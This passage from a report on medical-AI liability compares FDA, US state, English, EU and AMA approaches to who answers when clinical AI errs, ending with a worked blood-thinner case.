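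The test concerns what the maker intends and discloses, and doesn't require anyone to check whether clinicians read the explanation. Software that passes can reach hospitals without FDA evaluation, which leaves the clinician's review as the main safeguard. Software that fails is still allowed, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices.

Passing or failing the FDA's test also doesn't decide a malpractice claim. A patient could use the FDA's reasoning to argue that a doctor had the means to check a recommendation and didn't, while a doctor could use it to argue that nobody could have reviewed an urgent alert in the time available.

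#### State laws that require review

Some states have made the clinician's review a legal duty. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review every record it creates. They must also tell patients that they use AI. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

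California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider approve each draft. But in the experiment with planted errors, most of the doctors who edited such drafts did not adequately address the mistakes, so an unlabelled message isn't necessarily safer.

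These laws help a patient whose doctor skipped the review, but they help much less if the doctor glanced at the draft and signed it, because they don't specify how long a review should take or what the doctor should compare the output with.

### England and Wales: an old test for a new tool

English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor was negligent. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis, so following a common practice is no defence if the practice is illogical.

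No English court has yet settled how the test applies to an AI-supported diagnosis. The closest thing to an authority is a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published it on 7 July 2026. The statement concludes that existing law can deal with most harms from AI. It doesn't bind any court, but judges have often cited the group's earlier statements, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*.

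The taskforce says that the reasonable care a clinician must take is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or who fails to oversee its output, may be found negligent. Under English law as the taskforce describes it, a clinician should therefore review the AI's output, but may rely on a tool where that is reasonable.

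If a doctor properly uses a well-tested tool and its output is wrong, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that she acted reasonably and that the claim against her should therefore fail. A doctor can be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who has no AI system for finding tumours, although a highly effective one was available at reasonable cost. If courts accept this, a doctor who distrusts all AI will eventually need a reason that stands up to logical analysis.

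#### The hospital's duty and the maker's

After consulting on a draft, the taskforce added what may be the most important part of the statement for patients. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to its patients, which means it stays responsible for how work is done even when it gives that work to someone else. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that this holds even if the trust was not careless in allowing the tool. The trust can try to recover money from the developer under its contract or a 1978 law on sharing liability.

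The law is less clear when nobody was careless. If the developer tested the software well, the trust bought it sensibly and the radiologist used it properly, a court may find that the patient was harmed despite receiving reasonable care. The law on non-delegable duties developed around human contractors, whose work a court can compare with that of a careful person. A judge will have to decide whether to compare the software's reading with a careful radiologist's, or to ask only whether the developer was careful.

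NHS Resolution, a public body, handles negligence claims against NHS trusts in England and pays compensation from a scheme to which the trusts contribute, so a hospital doctor who makes a mistake with AI is unlikely to pay the patient herself. Her own risk is a complaint to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors and can restrict or end their right to practise. In its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, the council tells doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, which is hard when they haven't been told a tool's error rates. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) notes that courts consider professional guidance when they set the standard of care, so detailed rules on checking AI could shape negligence law too.

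A developer may also owe the patient a duty. The taskforce's example is software that interprets scans, whose developer knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). Evidence that experts overlook a particular kind of error could therefore help a patient who sues the developer. It could also help the radiologist, by showing that careful colleagues would have missed the error too.

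Strict product liability offers English patients little protection. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and the taskforce considers that pure software probably falls outside it. A scanner with built-in AI may count as a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults probably doesn't, even though the same model could make the same mistake in either form. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act and expects to consult on changes.

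#### Proving what the AI did

Causation may be harder to prove than fault. If a doctor used the software badly, the patient has to show what would have happened if the doctor had used it well. The taskforce suggests experiments in which an expert runs the software again. This should work for a model that gives the same output for the same scan, if the hospital kept the version it used. It works less well for a language model, which can give a different answer to the same question each time.

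Courts may also be more lenient about gaps in a patient's case when the other side failed to keep evidence it should have kept, such as a developer's record of the inputs or a professional's note of why she trusted an output. Clyde & Co therefore advise clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked and why they agreed with the answer. A doctor who types a question into her own phone usually leaves no such record in the hospital's files.

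When several parties have contributed to one injury, the patient may only have to prove that a party's carelessness materially contributed to the damage, not that it was decisive. In *Fairchild*, a case about asbestos, the House of Lords went further and accepted proof of a material increase in risk, because no one could show scientifically which exposure had caused the disease. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply either approach to AI. However, judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and a patient would be unwise to depend on it.

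### European Union: oversight by design and liability without fault

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

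This comes closer than the American or English rules to covering what review requires. It still doesn't address the time reviewers need, and clinicians who know about automation bias can still be swayed by it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

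An injured patient can't get compensation under the AI Act and has to rely on national negligence law or product liability instead. The EU planned a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it. That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the directive with the English approach, and the difference for patients is large.

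The directive treats software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the maker refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut that presumption.

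These rules address several of the difficulties patients face in the United States and England. They don't make every wrong output a defect, because the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A maker could argue that people aren't entitled to expect software that never misses a bleed.

How clinicians use the software in practice may matter, because courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions. If a maker's own data show that radiologists spend only a few seconds on unflagged scans, a warning to review every image may not be enough to make the product legally safe. Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, poor design for human oversight could therefore help a patient win compensation.

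The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules will govern many systems already in hospitals. It also doesn't change the standard of care for doctors. When a German patient sues a radiologist, the outcome still depends largely on what the court's medical expert considers acceptable.

### Utah: renewing prescriptions without a clinician's review

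Almost all of these rules assume that a clinician stands between the AI and the patient. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI often renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a clinician in between. The state agreed to relax some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could run the pilot. The patient answers the software's questions, and if the software finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

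The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioid painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. According to the state and the company, physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acted alone in that class. The software would refer doubtful cases to a doctor, an approach known as selective deferral.

Suppose the software renews a blood pressure medicine for a woman whose kidneys are failing, and she comes to harm. No doctor made the decision to renew it, so a court would have no individual doctor's decision to compare with that of a careful physician. The pharmacist who dispensed the medicine may owe her a duty, but he has only the prescription and his own records to check. Her main claim would be against Doctronic. She could argue that the company was practising medicine and should meet a physician's standard, or that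 its software was a defective product. Doctronic has said it carries malpractice insurance for the system, which makes it more likely that she could be paid but doesn't settle which standard a court would apply.

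## Arguments over who should be accountable

Asking who is accountable for an AI-supported decision can mean asking who made it, who deserves blame for it, or who should compensate the injured patient. These can be different parties. If an English hospital doctor carelessly signs a report that repeats the software's mistake, she made the decision and deserves some blame, but the NHS scheme pays the patient. If the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker all took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the injured patient may still be unable to work.

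People arguing about accountability often confuse who made a decision, who is to blame for it, and who should pay for any harm. A doctor with the final say made the decision, but that doesn't show she is to blame for it. A software company may be the best party to pay even if it did nothing wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people are morally responsible for an act only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, apply both conditions to doctors who diagnose with AI. The doctor appears to meet both, because she makes the final diagnosis and the AI's output is only one piece of information, but she has no control over the data that went into the model. She also often can't tell why it gave a particular result, which makes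 a faulty result harder to notice. The AI can't take over her share of the responsibility, because it isn't a moral agent.

Not knowing something about a product only sometimes excuses a doctor. If she never read the instructions, she is to blame for not knowing which kinds of bleed it ignores. But she isn't to blame for not knowing how often it is wrong at her hospital if nobody has measured that.

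A doctor who relies on an AI system controls whether to use its output but doesn't know whether a particular output is right, so it is fair to hold her accountable only for the choice to rely on it. That choice is sound if others have tested the tool on patients like hers and she knows the results. An occasional error at the expected rate is then no reason to blame her. Relying on the tool is a bad choice if she uses it for something its makers warned against. If her department told her to act on the output, the choice was mostly the department's.

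A doctor who reviews the AI's output can also be accountable for the particular result, provided she had the time and authority to change it and some evidence of her own to compare it with. Without these, she was relying on the AI, even if the hospital's policy calls it review, and much of the blame belongs to whoever put her in that position.

Joint decisions meet the two conditions best, because the doctor has formed an opinion and knows her reasons for it. But Ammeling and colleagues point out that a doctor can't exchange arguments with the systems they discuss, as she could with another doctor who disagreed, and this also makes it harder for her to explain the diagnosis to the patient. Language models have weakened this objection, since a doctor can now ask one for its reasons and dispute them. However, a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, so she can be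 responsible for how she handled the disagreement but not fully responsible for believing a plausible falsehood.

### The case for holding the clinician fully accountable

A harmed patient can ask the doctor what happened. If responsibility is spread over a hospital, a software company and several data suppliers, each can refer the patient to another. Ammeling and colleagues list this shifting of responsibility, along with blaming the wrong party, among the risks of using AI in diagnosis.

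The doctor also has information about the patient that the software lacks. She may have heard that he stopped taking his tablets last month, or that he would refuse an operation. It makes sense to expect her to notice when an otherwise reasonable recommendation is wrong for him, if no one else can.

Accountability also gives a doctor more reason to take the time to open a scan that is probably clean, because she may have to answer for a missed bleed.

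Some people in medicine and industry accept this view, at least in part. Medical Economics quotes Curtis, a speaker on a panel about AI, as saying that physicians "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis also wanted the law to make developers disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), from Cognizant, an IT consultancy that works with health companies, likewise says that the clinician makes the final decision and remains professionally responsible for it. It adds that it's difficult to hold her accountable for a defect deep inside the system if she can't see how confident the system is.

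The public seems to want a doctor in this role. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review.

Doctors' organisations also want doctors to have the final say. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. If doctors insist on the final say, it's hard for them to disclaim responsibility for how they use it.

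### The liability sink

The main objection is that the doctor may have the final say but little control over the system, and so become a "liability sink", a person who bears the legal blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Medical Protection, a British not-for-profit organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, used the term in a June 2026 report. According to the report, as quoted by Phillips, a doctor who rejects sound AI advice may face an allegation of negligence, and one who follows bad advice becomes "the obvious target for a damages claim". Medical Protection has the same worry about AI scribes and triage software, where doctors may not think of themselves as having taken advice.

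Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, a team that included researchers from Johns Hopkins, published the commentary *Calibrating AI Reliance* in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They argued that doctors are being asked to follow the AI whenever it is right and overrule it whenever it is wrong, which no human can do.

The earlier example of 100 cases shows why this is a burden even for an excellent doctor. She gets 80 right alone and the AI gets 90. Suppose that with the AI she accepts 14 of its 16 useful corrections and keeps 5 of her own 6 right answers. She now gets 93 right, more than either alone, and makes 7 errors instead of 20. But in two of those seven cases she rejected the AI's right answer, and in another she abandoned her own. If the hospital's software recorded both opinions, a lawyer for any of these three patients can use the right answer on file as evidence against her, even though the AI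 has made her a much better doctor.

A defender of full accountability can reply that the law requires reasonable care, and that a doctor who chose wrongly in three of 22 disagreements seems to have met that standard. Reasonable care is the legal test, but mock jurors were harsh on radiologists who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. A doctor also can't prove that she chose correctly in the other 19 disagreements unless somebody kept a record.

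Doctors often lack the information they would need to use algorithms with even ordinary care. For example, a federal rule against discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed that part of the rule. A family doctor who sees 20 patients a day can't discover that a risk score works less well for one ethnic group, but the score's maker or a large hospital could by comparing thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes.

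This also weakens the argument that doctors should be liable because liability encourages them to look for errors. Liability can't help doctors find errors they have no way to detect, and experienced doctors often miss detectable ones when they review AI drafts. When doctors pay for the errors, the companies and hospitals that could prevent them have less reason to do so. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that the party responsible is often the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer of the technology, and that putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

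One good argument for holding doctors accountable when they use AI is that they have always depended on drugs and blood tests they didn't make and can't inspect, and nobody thinks this excuses them from practising carefully. But when a faulty analyser reports a normal potassium level, we don't usually blame the doctor who believed it. AI output is more like a junior colleague's opinion than a potassium level if the doctor could have checked it. She should answer for how she examined a box the AI drew on a CT scan, but not in the same way for a risk score she had no means of examining.

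### What the AMA wants

The AMA published three texts on the subject within a month. The first, on 13 October 2026, was a non-binding framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four parts: what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. Under the framework, health care providers should assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the philosophers' two conditions, but add the ability to prevent harm.

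Later that month the AMA issued a brief on liability for clinical AI in general. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The brief argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between the AI and the patient when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

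*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. If a medical practice has agreed to indemnify a software company, and a court orders the company to pay a patient $500,000, the company can require the practice to cover that amount. A law that makes vendors liable achieves little if vendors can use these clauses to shift the costs back to practices.

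On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, went further. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe the main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- They should also have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool, or decline to follow its recommendation.
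- When a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable.
- Hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The AMA represents physicians, and its list of demands would move costs away from them. That doesn't make the demands wrong, but critics could exploit problems with two of them.

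Protection for doctors who used a tool "as intended" depends on who defines the intended use. Many makers state that a clinician should review every output. If a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation without reviewing it properly, the maker can say that she didn't use the product as intended, and she loses her protection when she needs it. Makers would also have an incentive to write instructions that require more review than wards have time for. The protection would work better if it depended on whether the hospital had made that review possible.

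Protection for declining AI advice could be too broad. It should cover a doctor who rejects a flag after looking at the scan again, but not one who ignores every flag because she dislikes computers. In Kenya, clinicians often departed from good AI advice without a sound reason. English lawyers are moving away from such protection, since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a doctor may be negligent for not using a highly effective tool. A doctor protected both when she follows the AI and when she rejects it would be accountable for little except misuse.

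The AMA is asking for new laws and still has to persuade legislators to pass them. KFF reports that in the Congress that begins in January 2027, some Democrats plan to introduce legislation clarifying when technology companies are liable for harmful AI output.

### Treating AI as a product

Medical Protection also wants law reform, but it concentrates on product liability. As Phillips explains, it objects that the Consumer Protection Act probably does not cover standalone software, and it contrasts this with the European reforms.

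Phillips has reservations about product liability because it puts the whole claim on the maker, even where the hospital did most of the damage. Under negligence law, a court can look at what each party did, and may find fault both with a hospital that introduced a tool irresponsibly and with a maker that exaggerated how well it worked. She still sees the attraction of product liability, because proving what caused an injury can seem impossible when many companies contributed to a tool that is hard to explain. Nobody can yet predict how a negligence claim will turn out either, because there are so few rulings on medical AI.

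She also suggests that someone in the hospital's procurement team has a duty, to the doctor as well as the patient, to assess the tool, understand it and keep monitoring it. This duty fits the control condition well, since a doctor can reasonably say that testing software isn't her job.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to identify. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

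Both positions are about monitoring and don't say who should compensate patients. Calculating how often the tool is wrong requires both the maker's knowledge of the model and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients. If each considers this the other's job, nobody will produce the error rates that doctors need to rely on the tool safely. KFF describes a new California law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.

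### What patients need

None of the organisations above speaks for patients, whose interests differ from those of doctors, hospitals and AI makers. Phillips notes that patients have no choice about whether their hospital uses AI. An injured patient mainly needs a defendant who can pay and a claim she can prove.

Making the vendor liable may not give her either. The company could be insolvent or in another country, and she would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused her injury. Medical Brief reports that Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, also warns that the defendants may blame one another and that their contracts may already have shifted liability between them.

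The AMA's proposals could also leave some injured patients without compensation. They would make vendors liable for defective products, but a product can make mistakes without being defective. If software with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses a bleed and the doctor used it as intended, the product may not be defective and the doctor is protected. The patient might then have nobody to claim from, unless the hospital had required the tool. The insurance the AMA wants vendors to carry wouldn't help, because it pays only when the vendor is liable.

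One remedy is to let the patient claim full compensation from the hospital, which then tries to recover money from the AI's maker or others. The non-delegable duty of an NHS trust in England already works somewhat like this. Another remedy is no-fault compensation, which the paper about the junior doctor with a chest-pain patient advocates in its title. A public fund would pay for injuries from medical care without proof of carelessness or a defect, but the patient would still have to show that her care, not her illness, caused the injury.

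Some patients want an explanation, or want to know that the same thing won't happen to someone else, and compensation from a fund can leave them without either. This is another reason to treat payment and blame separately. A fund can pay quickly while the hospital investigates and a medical board decides whether the doctor should face consequences. The national federation of US medical boards began work on recommendations about clinical AI in October 2026, according to KFF.

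### One case under each proposal

One of the AMA's examples, according to Bettelheim, is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete or outdated information that the physician can't verify. Suppose a 74-year-old woman in a US hospital needs a blood thinner that the kidneys clear from the body. The hospital requires its physicians to consult an AI system for the dose. Four days ago, the link that sends new laboratory results to the system and to her record failed, and nobody noticed. Since then, a test has shown that her kidneys are failing. The AI recommends a full dose based on last week's result, and the screen shows "kidney function normal" without a value or a date. The physician prescribes that dose. The woman bleeds into her brain, and her losses come to $500,000.

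The physician made the decision, but she deserves little blame because she could not have known that the result was out of date. The hospital controlled the link and could have installed an alarm, and the maker could have shown the date on the screen, which it controlled.

| Approach | Who would probably pay | What the parties would have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physician fully accountable | The physician's insurer | She repeats blood tests before following any advice, or avoids the tool. The maker and the hospital have little reason to change anything. |
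| AMA policy | The maker, if the missing date is a defect, and the hospital, because it required the tool | The maker shows dates. The hospital monitors the link, or declares the tool optional. |
| AI as a product | The maker, if the product is defective | The maker shows dates and refuses to advise on old results. The hospital may leave checking to the maker. |
| Shares according to control and knowledge | The hospital and the maker, perhaps 60% and 40% | Each fixes its own part, and pays lawyers to argue that the other's share should be larger. |
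| Hospital pays first | The hospital, which may recover some of it from the maker | The hospital monitors the link and buys from makers that can afford to repay it. |
| No-fault fund | The fund | Little changes, unless the fund charges more to hospitals and makers that cause more injuries. |

"Fully accountable" in the first row means that the physician answers for the result even though she couldn't have known. Under ordinary negligence law she would have a good defence, and the patient would have to bring a claim against the others.

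The effort needed to prevent the error counts heavily against making the physician pay. If the hospital's doctors receive 100,000 such recommendations a year, spending 30 seconds tracing the laboratory result for each one would take about 830 hours. The check wouldn't have helped here anyway, because the record was also out of date. Adding a date to the screen takes one software change, and the hospital's engineers would only have to set up an alarm on the link once.

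The AMA's policy gets the incentives mostly right, but the hospital can easily get around it by calling the tool optional while scheduling so many patients per doctor that nobody could manage without it. Product liability has a different weakness in this case, because the maker will argue that its software worked correctly on the data it received and that the hospital's broken link was the cause. The patient would answer that links fail often enough that a safe product should allow for it.

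Dividing the payment according to each party's control and knowledge matches blame most closely, but it puts the patient at some risk. If the hospital's share of a $500,000 payment is 60% and the maker's is 40%, the hospital owes her $300,000 and the maker owes her $200,000. If the maker is bankrupt, she loses the $200,000 unless her state's law makes the hospital cover it. When the hospital pays the full amount first, it bears that risk instead, and it chose the maker and could have checked the maker's finances.

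Every approach that involves a lawsuit requires the patient to find out which laboratory result the AI used. Cognizant notes that the EU's AI Act will make hospitals keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A hospital could meet that minimum and still delete the log before a patient's lawyer asks for it a year later.

If the screen did show the date, a physician who overlooks "result from last week" beside a dangerous drug deserves some of the blame, because the information was in front of her. But the maker of a tool that uses 40 pieces of information could then display all 40 with their dates and claim that anything the physician overlooks is her responsibility. She would have more information but no more time to read it, and would again be a liability sink. A court or legislature could prevent this by asking whether the maker had a safer option than disclosure. In this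 case it did, since the software could have withheld the dose until someone supplied a recent result.
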